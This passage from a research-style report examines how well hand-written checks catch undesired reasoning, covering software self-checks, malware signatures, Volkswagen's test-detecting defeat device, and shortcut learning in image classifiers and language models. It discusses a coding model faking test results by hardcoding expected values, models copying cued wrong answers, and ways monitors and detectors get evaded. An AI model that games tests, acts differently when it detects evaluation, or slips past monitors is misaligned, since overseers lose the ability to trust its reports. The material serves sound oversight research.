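However, the students' checks exposed six faults that voting, a much more laborious method, had missed. Researchers had previously run 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs and compared the results to find versions that disagreed with the others. Leveson and colleagues attributed the difference to the checks' access to the programs' internal state, since voting compares only final results.

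A faulty program can still output the right answer, as in the 3n+1 problem, where the program finds the longest chain that starts from any number in a given range. Some programmers have given the number 1 a chain length of 4 instead of 1, because their program applies the rule once before checking whether it has finished (1, 4, 2, 1). For the inputs 1 and 3, this program still correctly outputs 8, because the chain from 3 is longer than the wrong chain from 1. Twenty-eight correct programs would all output 8 too, so comparing the outputs wouldn't reveal the fault. A check inside the program that the chain from 1 has length 1 would fail immediately.

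This is the best argument from conventional software for examining a system's internals as well as its output. A coding model might likewise give an acceptable answer after unacceptable reasoning, and comparing answers would not reveal it. But the students who found the six faults could see which variable held which quantity.

### Thousands of wrong programs

The experiment with 24 students does not show whether better or more numerous checks would have detected more of the faults. The Online Judge has far more data, with over 2.5 million programs for more than 1,500 problems. Van der Meulen ran the submitted programs on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs each for most of the problems he analysed, and recorded which inputs made them fail.

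For the 3n+1 problem, 13,575 people made first attempts, of which 5,506 were correct and 8,069 were wrong. The wrong programs fell into 1,012 groups that each failed in the same way, even though the task takes only about 40 lines of code. For some other problems, there were as many as 81 groups for every 100 wrong programs, so most wrong programs failed in a way that no other program did. Even in very small programs, then, one kind of failure can come from many different mechanisms.

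However, only a few of the groups were common. Of the first attempts at the 3n+1 problem, 3,585, or 44% of the wrong ones, output 0 whenever the first input was larger than the second. The programmers had apparently assumed that the smaller number would come first. Checking that the answer is at least 1 catches this fault every time it causes a wrong answer. But some programs with the same oversight output 1 instead of 0 and pass the check. Swapping the inputs and comparing the answers exposes both versions. Neither check can detect the mistake about the chain from 1, which occurred in 237 programs, because 4 is a plausible length and swapping the inputs does not change it.

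Van der Meulen found that checks made undetected failures less likely across the problems where he could formulate sensible ones. But the improvement was inconsistent, and he described it as "fairly random" whether a check matched the faults people had made. Comparing two independently written programs worked much better. For reliable programs, the comparison reduced the chance of an undetected failure by a factor of about 100 on average, although the two programs sometimes shared a fault.

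It is not clear whether checks become less useful as programs improve. *On the effectiveness of run-time checks* (van der Meulen, Strigini and Revilla, 2005), an earlier paper on three of the problems, reported that checks helped most in unreliable programs. The thesis, which also drew on later experiments, reported that they helped reliable programs just as much. It also found that the checks did almost no harm, unlike those in the 1990 experiment. This may be because one researcher chose a few simple checks and applied them from outside, whereas the students had to insert theirs into code they had just learned to read.

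The Online Judge programs are small, and students probably wrote most of them, so the results may not carry over to large systems. But the selection of problems favoured the checks, because the researcher left out every problem for which he could not think of a good check. A developer who needs to monitor a particular kind of reasoning cannot switch to another kind that is easier to check.

### Signatures in computer security

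The programs in these experiments stayed the same while people wrote checks for them. Security analysts have long experience with hand-written rules for targets that change. YARA is a widely used tool that searches files for patterns typical of malicious software. An analyst lists some patterns and then states which combination of them should raise an alarm. The rule on written reasoning from the coding example would look like this:

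```
rule faked_result {
    strings:
        $a = "hardcode"
        $b = "test case"
    condition:
        $a and $b
}
```

Snort applies similar rules to network traffic. A rule might raise an alarm when an outside message to a particular service contains a byte sequence from a known attack. Analysts call such rules signatures.

Signatures have lasted because attackers reuse their tools. An analyst who examines malicious software on one computer can write a rule that protects thousands of others, and anyone can read the rule to see why it raised an alarm. Before publishing a new rule, analysts can also estimate its false alarm rate directly by running it on a large collection of harmless files.

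The miss rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on what attackers do next. An attacker who learns that a rule looks for a certain phrase can change it, or compress or encrypt the program so that the phrase appears only when the program runs. If the rules are public, the attacker can test new software against them before using it. Analysts therefore update their rules constantly and prefer to target things that are hard for an attacker to change. Replacing a name in a file takes seconds, but an attacker who wants to steal passwords has to get to where the computer stores them. A rule that detects unusual access to that location can catch attackers who use entirely different software. This is the shared-step approach from the previous section.

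Security teams also usually combine signatures with learned detectors, limits on what each program may do, and people who investigate alarms. When a signature misses an attack, one of these may still catch it, and an analyst can then write a new rule. A developer who uses a rule as the only check on a model's reasoning can't correct a miss this way unless some other method reveals it.

### Finding Volkswagen's defeat device

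The Volkswagen emissions scandal provides the closest thing in conventional software to a successful test for undesired internal reasoning. Regulators measured cars' exhaust in a laboratory while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds on rollers. The engine software in many Volkswagen diesel cars recognised this schedule and kept emissions low for as long as the test seemed to be under way. On the road, it turned down some of the emissions controls, and some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Such a mechanism is legally known as a defeat device. The cars' emissions were fine during the test, but the software kept them low for a reason that no regulator would have accepted.

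Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It* (2017), worked out how the device operated from the firmware, the software stored in the car's engine control unit. They found a signal innocuously named "acoustic condition", which was 1 when the software treated the car as being under test and 0 in normal driving. The signal could become 1 only if temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges when the engine started, which they usually were. For each known test, the software stored two curves giving the shortest and longest distance the car should have travelled by each moment. If the car's actual distance went outside these limits, the software ruled out that test for the rest of the drive. Once it had ruled out every test, it set the signal to 0.

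The defeat device was a hand-written, one-sided test. It treated every drive as a laboratory test until the evidence ruled this out, so its mistakes merely made a few ordinary drives cleaner than necessary. Mistaking a laboratory test for an ordinary drive could have exposed the manufacturer. General Motors had used a cruder version in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Because laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, the software treated a running air conditioner as proof that no test was taking place.

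To look for the device in other cars, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff that analyses firmware without running it. The program first locates a standard function that reads a value from a stored curve. It then searches for two uses of this function that meet three conditions:

- both look up the same point in time;
- they use different curves;
- the two results feed into a single comparison, such as a check that the distance lies between them.

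Many parts of an engine's software read values from curves, so these conditions narrow the search to code that checks whether something stays within a moving range. CurveDiff then extracts the curves and compares them with the published emission tests. The tests specify speeds and the curves specify distances, so it first converts the speeds to distances by adding them up over time. It also ignores the last 10% of each test, because some devices stopped following the schedule shortly before the end.

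The researchers collected 963 firmware files. CurveDiff analysed 924 of them, while 20 took too long and 19 could not be processed. (The paper's introduction gives the number analysed as 926.) CurveDiff reported a defeat device in 406 files, or 44% of the 924. In 333 of these, at least one stored test profile was active. In the other 73, the manufacturer had switched the check off by setting the curves to values that no drive could satisfy. A typical file took less than two minutes to analyse.

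A match with a published emission test is strong evidence, because it is hard to think of an innocent reason for engine software to compare a car's journey with a regulator's test schedule. The researchers also confirmed some cases by hand, and in 247 files they confirmed automatically that the signal changed the settings for exhaust gas recirculation, a method of reducing nitrogen oxides. But they had no independent list of which files contained a device, so they could not calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate. Some of the 518 files in which CurveDiff found nothing may have contained a device that it was not designed to detect.

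The Fiat 500X, a car from another manufacturer whose engine control unit also came from Bosch, shows that this can happen. The researchers found no curves in its software that described an emission test. The software reduced how often it cleaned out a part that traps nitrogen oxides once the engine had been running for 1,600 seconds, about as long as a standard test. This has much the same effect as Volkswagen's device but needs only a timer, so CurveDiff could not detect it. The researchers found it by reading Bosch's documentation, which labelled one block of logic "homologation", meaning official approval of a vehicle, and a parallel block "real driving".

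Contag and colleagues list several other ways to evade their program, CurveDiff, such as comparing speed or engine torque, rather than distance, with the schedule. No manufacturer was trying to evade CurveDiff, because it did not exist when they wrote the firmware. It searched for a known device after the fact, and it might have done much worse as a permanent inspection that manufacturers could prepare for.

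*Catching defeat devices*, a white paper from the International Council on Clean Transportation, describes a seven-step method for inspectors who cannot read the code and demonstrates it on two Mercedes-Benz cars. The method uses only tests on the vehicle, which are meant to reveal suspicious changes in emissions without explaining the software that causes them. Inspectors don't need to know the form of the device in advance, but they still have to choose driving conditions in which it behaves differently. Kirill Levchenko, one of the researchers behind CurveDiff, said in a UC San Diego news release that laboratory tests on rollers were no longer enough.

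### Conditions that a neural network lacks

CurveDiff worked on hundreds of files because the researchers could understand the firmware, knew what to look for, and could expect it to take a similar form each time. Developers checking a trained network have these advantages to a much smaller degree, even though they have better access to its internals. The CurveDiff researchers had to get some of their files and documentation from websites for people who modify car engines, whereas the developer of a language model has every weight, can record every activation, and can repeat a run with one activation changed.

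The developer has no description of what the numbers mean. Bosch's documentation described the variables in the firmware, and a label was enough to raise suspicion about the Fiat timer, but training produces no such labels. In the 1990 experiment, some students chose the wrong variable even though they could read the program around it. Someone writing a rule on raw activations has to make the same choice among thousands of unnamed numbers per layer.

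CurveDiff could compare a suspicious curve with the exact schedule of a published emission test, which a cheating car would need to recognise. Developers checking whether a model fakes test results also lack an equivalent published reference. They may have examples of earlier tricks, but they have to find the pattern of activations that a new trick must produce by experiment.

The form of the computation also varies between neural networks. The function for reading curves changed little between firmware versions because it belonged to the operating system that the cars shared. In a neural network, even the numbering of the units is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A layer with 1,000 such units has 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 equivalent arrangements, and training does not favor any of them. A rule about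 unit 2,071 in layer 15 will therefore probably be useless in a separately trained model, even if that model fakes tests in exactly the same way.

Learned detectors can partly make up for the missing labels. A developer can train a detector to recognise "refers to the expected value" in each new model, then apply the same hand-written rule to its output. But the developer has to run experiments to find out what the detector responds to, while a programmer who checks a variable called `distance` can read the code that calculates it.

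## Experiments on classifiers that give right answers for the wrong reasons

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs with and without a horse. Image classifiers are useful for studying undesired internal reasoning because researchers can change one part of a picture and see whether the answer changes. Several research groups have found classifiers that scored well on standard tests by using a cue that their developers would have rejected. A simple hand-written test was often enough to confirm the problem, but only after someone suspected the right cue.

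### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails in harder conditions, such as real-world use. In their simplest example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules could sort these pictures correctly, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would use shape, but the network learned to use location. When the researchers put the stars and moons in other places, its accuracy fell to chance.

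An ordinary test could not have revealed this. Developers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so any pattern in one is also in the other. All three rules score perfectly on such a test, even with more pictures from the same source. Only pictures that break the pattern can distinguish the rules, and the tester has to choose which pattern to break. Varying the size of the shapes would expose a rule that counts white pixels, but a rule based on location would still pass.

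### Why training favours a shortcut

Training adjusts a network's numbers to reduce a measure of error called the loss. It gives no extra credit for using the feature that the developer had in mind. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, with equally many of each, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of the photographs. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A network that always says 50% has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. One that uses only the background, and gives 95% to the animal that the background suggests, has a loss of

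0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20.

The background alone therefore removes about 71% of the loss. Only the remaining 0.20 gives training any reason to use the animal.

Geirhos and colleagues add that cross-entropy loss encourages networks to stop learning once they find a simple predictor, and that the standard training algorithms favour simple functions. Which functions are simple depends on the network as well as the data. For example, a convolutional network, which applies the same operation at every position in a picture, could not have learned the location rule for stars and moons. A developer therefore can't predict from the photographs alone which shortcut a network will learn.

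The same numbers show how a good test score can hide the shortcut. Two hypothetical classifiers each label 1,000 test photographs. One uses only the background, while the other uses only the animal and is right 95% of the time, whatever the background.

| Classifier uses | All 1,000 photographs | 950 where background and animal agree | 50 where they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 95% | 100% | 0% |
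| Animal only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The overall score is 0.95a + 0.05c, where a is the accuracy on photographs whose background matches the animal and c is the accuracy on those whose background conflicts with it. An overall score of 95% is compatible with any value of c from 0% to 100%. A tester who suspects that the classifier relies on the background can score the 50 conflicting photographs separately. If every background matched its animal, the tester would have to make conflicting photographs.

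With more than two categories, a classifier might score low on the conflicting cases either because it follows the cue or because odd pictures confuse it. To distinguish the two, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), which gives objects misleading textures, also records how often a classifier picks the category that matches the texture. A confused classifier would spread its mistakes over many categories.

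### A horse classifier that used a source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues examined two systems that recognised objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network and the other used an older statistical method called Fisher vectors. Both had excellent test scores on categories including horses.

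The researchers computed a heatmap for each decision by working backwards from the final score and dividing it among the pixels. For a photograph of a horse, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag with the picture's source. About one in five horse photographs had such a tag.

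To check this, the researchers edited some photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

Nobody had designed a test for source tags because nobody had noticed them in the dataset, which people rarely look through in full. The heatmap led researchers to suspect that the classifier was relying on the tag, and edited photographs confirmed it. The test was trivial to write once someone knew about the tag.

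The title of the paper refers to Hans, a horse that appeared to understand human language. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see their faces. Covering the questioner's face is a good test for this, but a tester would have to suspect that faces matter before thinking to try it.

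Reading heatmaps one by one takes a lot of work, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It found four ways that the Fisher vector classifier arrived at "horse". One used the horse and rider, another used wooden hurdles and other signs of riding, and two used the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones. This supports the theoretical argument's premise that many mechanisms can lead to the same output, even within one fairly simple classifier.

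The neural network had passed the source-tag test, but the program found a shortcut in how it recognised aeroplanes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the borders of the others. For aeroplanes, the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed this. Changing the way they filled the borders strongly affected the network's answers.

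### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Medical images are a harder case because most people cannot see what a correct decision should be based on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. The 158,323 images came from Mount Sinai Hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

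A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was also lower when each hospital's images were tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. This pattern makes sense if the network was partly relying on recognising the hospital, which doesn't help when all the images come from the same one.

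A classifier can score well on the combined images just by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the two hospitals' pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied 80% of the images without pneumonia. In a random pair of one image with pneumonia and one without, the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH about 73% of the time. Counting pairs from the same hospital as half correct gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for a rule that used only the hospital. They also trained a network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH.

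To find out whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem, they assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the split between the hospitals varied. They trained a network on each set:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
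| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals differed more, the networks did better on the ordinary test but tended to do worse elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but the gap is large and appears in both directions. This pattern is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which could have other causes, such as different patients or labelling.

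Zech and colleagues ran the study because they suspected that performance might not carry over to other hospitals, but they planned the work on recognising hospitals only after they had trained and tested the pneumonia networks. Heatmaps then showed that a metal token, which technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, was an especially strong clue to the hospital. A developer might respond with a test that covers the token and checks whether the answer changes. A network could pass that test and still rely on which hospital the image came from, because most parts of an image were enough to identify the hospital without the token. In a sample of NIH images divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

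A preprint of the study, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), describes a network that separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a network could also use the department as a cue when predicting pneumonia. The researchers noticed only when they looked through the images that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that one stored its images with inverted colours.

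### COVID-19 models

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that appeared to detect the disease on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, published 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained similar networks on two datasets. The first resembled the datasets used for the published models. Its COVID-19 images came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and all its other images came from the NIH, so any difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The images in the second dataset all came from one region of Spain.

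The networks had AUROCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset, but DeGrave and colleagues measured only 0.76 and 0.70 on images from the other dataset. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

The researchers had suspected a problem of this kind because the sick and healthy patients came from separate sources, according to the Allen School (2021), the team's computer science school at the University of Washington. But they had expected the Spanish dataset to be safer, and it was not.

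To find the cues, they used heatmaps and a second type of network that redraws a healthy patient's X-ray to look like a COVID-19 case, or the reverse. The second network changed features in the lungs, where real signs of the disease appear, but also the text markers for left and right and the brightness of the image borders. The researchers then swapped the markers between a COVID-19 image and a healthy one. In the healthy image, the first network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Because any clumsy edit might disturb a network, they repeated the experiment with 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only four had a larger effect.

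Testing at a new hospital would not have revealed all the shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that patient positioning differed similarly between COVID-19 and healthy images in both datasets, so a network that relied on positioning could do well on either. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

Researchers have since written checks for particular shortcuts in X-ray collections. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors that each respond to one cue, image sharpness or contrast, and checks whether that cue alone can separate COVID-19 patients from the others. The detectors could do this in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had put together. This rules out only those two cues in the three collections, because the detectors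 do not test for others, such as text markers or patient positioning.

### Tests that begin with a guess

Hand-written tests work well when the guess behind them is right. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using three rules of thumb, each of which usually gives the right answer:

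- **Lexical overlap:** say yes if the first sentence contains every word of the second. This fails for "The lawyer was thanked by the judge" and "The lawyer thanked the judge".
- **Subsequence:** say yes if the second sentence appears as an unbroken run of words in the first. This fails for "The pilot behind the waiter laughed" and "The waiter laughed".
- **Constituent:** say yes if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails for "If the singer left, the crowd cheered" and "The singer left".

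They built a test set called HANS from templates that produce sentence pairs for which these rules give the wrong answer. Templates make it easy to produce many test items. With 50 nouns, the single pattern "The X behind the Y laughed" gives 2,450 pairs, and the test writer knows the right answer to all of them. The models, including BERT, one of the best language models at the time, did very poorly on HANS even though they had scored well on ordinary test sentences.

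HANS is entirely hand-written, and it revealed something about how the models reached their answers, but it covers only three rules. Geirhos and colleagues mention other models that did well on the same task by detecting key words that happened to go with certain answers. Such a model might use none of the three rules, so a good result on HANS would not show that it was reasoning properly.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing language software. It helps people think of more guesses by having them fill in a table, with abilities such as handling negation along one side and types of test along the other. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples for one ability. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as a person's name in a film review,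 and the software fails if its answer changes. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way, such as adding "I hated it" to the review.

In one study, people with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs. In another, a company team used it to find new bugs in a commercial product they had already tested extensively. The students in the 1990 experiment on self-checks had no comparable aid, and they missed most of the known faults. A systematic list of things to try may therefore reduce the miss rate substantially. DeGrave and colleagues based their marker swap on CheckList's approach, which shows that the approach can also work for images.

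However, people can fill in such a table only with cues they can imagine. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. An experimenter who varied the colours, lighting and corridor width would have missed the smell. Geirhos and colleagues think people find it very hard to imagine solving a difficult task in any way other than their own.

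A test can be too narrow even when it is based on a correct guess about what a model relies on. Amazon once developed a hiring tool that preferred men. Geirhos and colleagues report that removing applicants' names did not solve the problem, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. The tool might well have passed an invariance test that swapped male and female first names, because that test would have looked for gender bias in the wrong place. Finding shortcuts that nobody suspects requires a different approach, which the next section covers.

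### Shortcuts in newer models

Researchers have continued to find shortcuts in much larger models. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns in questions about real images and tested them on 15 models that take images and text. Even the best models often relied on the patterns. Extra training on artificial examples helped with patterns the models had not seen, but made the models worse overall.

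*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models associate certain sentence structures with certain subjects, and do worse when a familiar structure appears with a different subject. The paper calls its results for two of the larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-4, speculative because nobody outside the companies could confirm that the training data contained the pattern. Outside researchers usually cannot inspect a commercial language model's training data, whereas Zech and colleagues could count the pneumonia cases at each hospital.

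A more direct method is to put a cue into the question and compare the answers with and without it. The cue might say that an expert thinks the answer is C, when C is wrong. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) measures the cue's effect as

P(answer = C | cue) − P(answer = C | no cue).

The second term is necessary because models tend to favour some options even without the cue. If a model picks C 20% of the time without the cue and 50% with it, the cue accounts for only 30 of the 50 percentage points.

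*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) used cues of this kind in multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 49.9% with irrelevant filler in place of a cue, 30.0% when the cue said that an expert favoured a wrong option, and 84.9% when the expert favoured the right one. Gemma switched to the expert's wrong answer on 66.0% of the questions it had answered correctly under neutral conditions, while Claude and Qwen did so on 37.0%. The study didn't report how often models switched to the same wrong option with filler alone, so its small effects are hard to interpret. For example, Claude followed a cue from another AI only 1.3% of the time, which could be noise, though the effects of the expert cue are probably too large to be explained that way.

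Following an expert is arguably not always a shortcut, since a person who is unsure of an answer would sensibly give weight to an expert's opinion. But a developer who wants to measure what a model knows, or who expects it to work through the problem, would still count switching to the expert's answer as undesired.

Models that write out their reasoning can take shortcuts too. In *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?* (2025), researchers gave models modified problems, each with a suggested answer and a chain of reasoning. When only one of these was correct, the other came from the original problem. The models got 56.58% of the problems right when only the suggested answer was correct, 41.39% when only the reasoning was correct, and 8.10% when both were wrong. They apparently relied more on the answer than on the steps that should have produced it.

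*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses the term "shortcut reasoning" for cases where a model reaches the right answer only if the prompt contains a hint. It tested whether reward models, which score other models' responses during training, could recognise such cases in mathematics and programming. They could not do so reliably, because the models being scored had written fluent justifications for answers they took from the hint. Comparing a model's answers with and without the hint is a much simpler check and doesn't depend on how convincing the justification is, but it works only because the researchers knew what the hint was.

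In a small controlled experiment, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems in which certain numbers made the final answer very likely to be 0, so a model could guess it without working out the intermediate step. Throughout training, the models skipped this step more often on problems that allowed the guess.

The effect still appears in larger models, but these studies do not show whether it shrinks as models grow, because they mostly compare models from different developers, which differ in much more than size. The results also vary a lot by task and model. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested four large models on small artificial tasks and measured how often removing one piece of the reasoning or evidence changed the answer. On film reviews with conflicting signals, such as bad acting but a beautiful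 story, the answer changed 28% to 35% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Opus and GPT-OSS-120B. For MiniMax-M2.5, it changed at least 66% of the time on every task. A developer would therefore need to test each model separately.

Detectors trained to monitor language models can themselves learn shortcuts. A later section discusses this possibility, which *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) investigates for detectors of false statements.

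### From a changed answer to the computation behind it

If changing only the cue reliably changes the answer, the answer depends on the cue. Researchers can establish this without access to the activations, but it leaves most of the computation unknown. In the experiment with the swapped X-ray markers, the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 for the COVID-19 image fell from more than 99.99% to nearly 99%. The marker had a large effect on the network's score, but other features were enough to keep the diagnosis the same.

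An unchanged answer is even harder to interpret. Suppose an X-ray contains a marker and a border, and either is enough for the network to answer COVID-19. Removing only one doesn't change the answer, although the network uses both. A test would have to remove both to reveal the problem, and with 20 possible cues there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to try.

A model can also use two routes at the same time when both are legitimate. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes work on how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its activations found features that calculate the sum and others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. When they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. They could not have told from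 the correct answer, 95, which of these routes had produced it.

A developer could make a conflict test for the coding model in the earlier sections by giving it an incorrect test case, in which removing "a" from "aba" must give "c". A correct function returns "b" and fails the test case. If the model instead writes a function that returns "c", its output depends on the expected value. The developer still would not know whether the model planned to fake the result or treated the test case as a more precise statement of what the user wanted.

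## Evidence on failure modes nobody has listed

Most of the shortcut tests in the previous section began with a suspicion. For example, someone noticed a source tag or guessed that a network might use text markers. Sometimes nobody suspects the right problem, and how much this matters depends on what the developer already knows.

In the easiest case, the developer knows both a failure mode and a sign of it. For example, a coding model may fake a result by returning the expected value as a constant, and the developer can write a rule to check for that constant. Sometimes the developer knows the failure mode but no sign of it. A developer can describe a model planning to fake a test, but nobody can write down which activations would reveal the plan. Sometimes nobody has thought of the failure mode at all. Lapuschkin and colleagues did not know that their network recognised aeroplanes partly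 by the blue filling at the edges of the pictures until they grouped their heatmaps.

A developer can write a test directly only when they know which sign of a failure mode to look for. If they know the failure mode but not its sign, they can collect examples and either search them for a sign or train a detector on them. If nobody has imagined the failure mode, the developer has no examples to start from.

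### What a perfect record proves

Suppose a developer tests a rule on 100 known, independent cases of faked results, and it catches them all. A rule that misses 3% of such cases would still catch all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%), so the developer can claim with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%. For n cases without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/n. To claim a miss rate below one in a million, the developer would need about three million independent cases without a miss.

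Even this limit applies only to cases like those in the sample. If 10% of the model's bad runs use a trick that none of the 100 cases contains, and the rule misses all of them, the overall miss rate is at least 10%. It is 12.7% if the rule also misses 3% of the other bad runs. Adding more cases of the known tricks would not reveal these misses.

Engineers who build life-critical systems, such as flight controls, face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. They may want software to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. To claim this rate with 95% confidence, they would need to run the software for about 342,000 years without a failure, or for 342 years on a thousand machines. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing cannot establish reliability at this level.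 They also found that extrapolating from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs still requires too much testing.

Multiplying the failure rates of several imperfect safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Two programs that each fail in one hour out of 100,000 would then both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. In a companion paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at these levels. A developer who writes three rules and multiplies their miss rates makes the same assumption. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly finds that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is relatively modest.

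Testing a language model is easier in one way, because a developer can run it on millions of prompts in parallel. Getting enough variety in the prompts is then harder than getting enough runs, since a million similar prompts provide little evidence about how the model behaves on other kinds.

### How likely the next failure is to be new

A log of past failures contains some information about types of failure that nobody has seen yet. The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a new type by dividing the number of types that appear exactly once by the total number of failures in the log. For example, if 12 of the 200 failures in a log are the only one of their type, that chance is about 12/200, or 6%.

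This works because a failure picked at random from the 200 has a 12/200 chance of being the only one of its type, in which case its type would be new to someone who had seen only the other 199. If the failures are independent and conditions stay the same, the next failure should be of a new type about as often.

The estimate also applies to the wrong programs that van der Meulen collected from the Online Judge. For the 3n+1 problem, 8,069 wrong programs fell into 1,012 groups. At most 1,012 programs could have been alone in their group, so the chance that the next wrong program would fail in a new way is at most about 13%. For the problems with as many as 81 groups for every 100 wrong programs, at least 62 of every 100 programs must have been alone in their group, so a tester who had studied them all would still have at least a 62% chance of seeing a new kind of failure next.

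For internal reasoning, the estimate has three serious weaknesses. Conditions rarely stay the same, because developers retrain models and users find new uses for them. The result also depends on how finely someone divides the failures into types, since finer divisions produce more types with a single member. Finally, the log contains only failures that somebody noticed, so the estimate leaves out the cases that matter most, such as a model faking a result well enough to pass every review.

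### Explanations and unsuspected cues

Researchers found the source tag in the horse photographs by using heatmaps, which might therefore be a good way to discover cues nobody suspects. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this on networks with deliberately planted shortcuts.

The researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In each experiment, they added a cue (a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one category. After training, they added the same cue to pictures from other categories. They counted a network as faulty if this switched its answer to the cue's category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if none of the cues did so more than 10% of the time.

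The researchers tried three kinds of explanation:

- heatmaps;
- concept scores, which measure how much the answer depends on a concept that a person has defined, such as "stripes";
- rankings of the training pictures that had the most influence on the answer.

The heatmaps worked fairly well when a picture contained the tag. On hand X-rays, they scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag, where 1 means identical. However, someone who doesn't suspect a tag may look only at pictures without one. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heatmaps for such pictures would not alert a user to the fault, because they were too similar to heatmaps from networks without it. Their evidence for this is not very convincing, since the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four heatmap methods, which is weak by the researchers' own scale.

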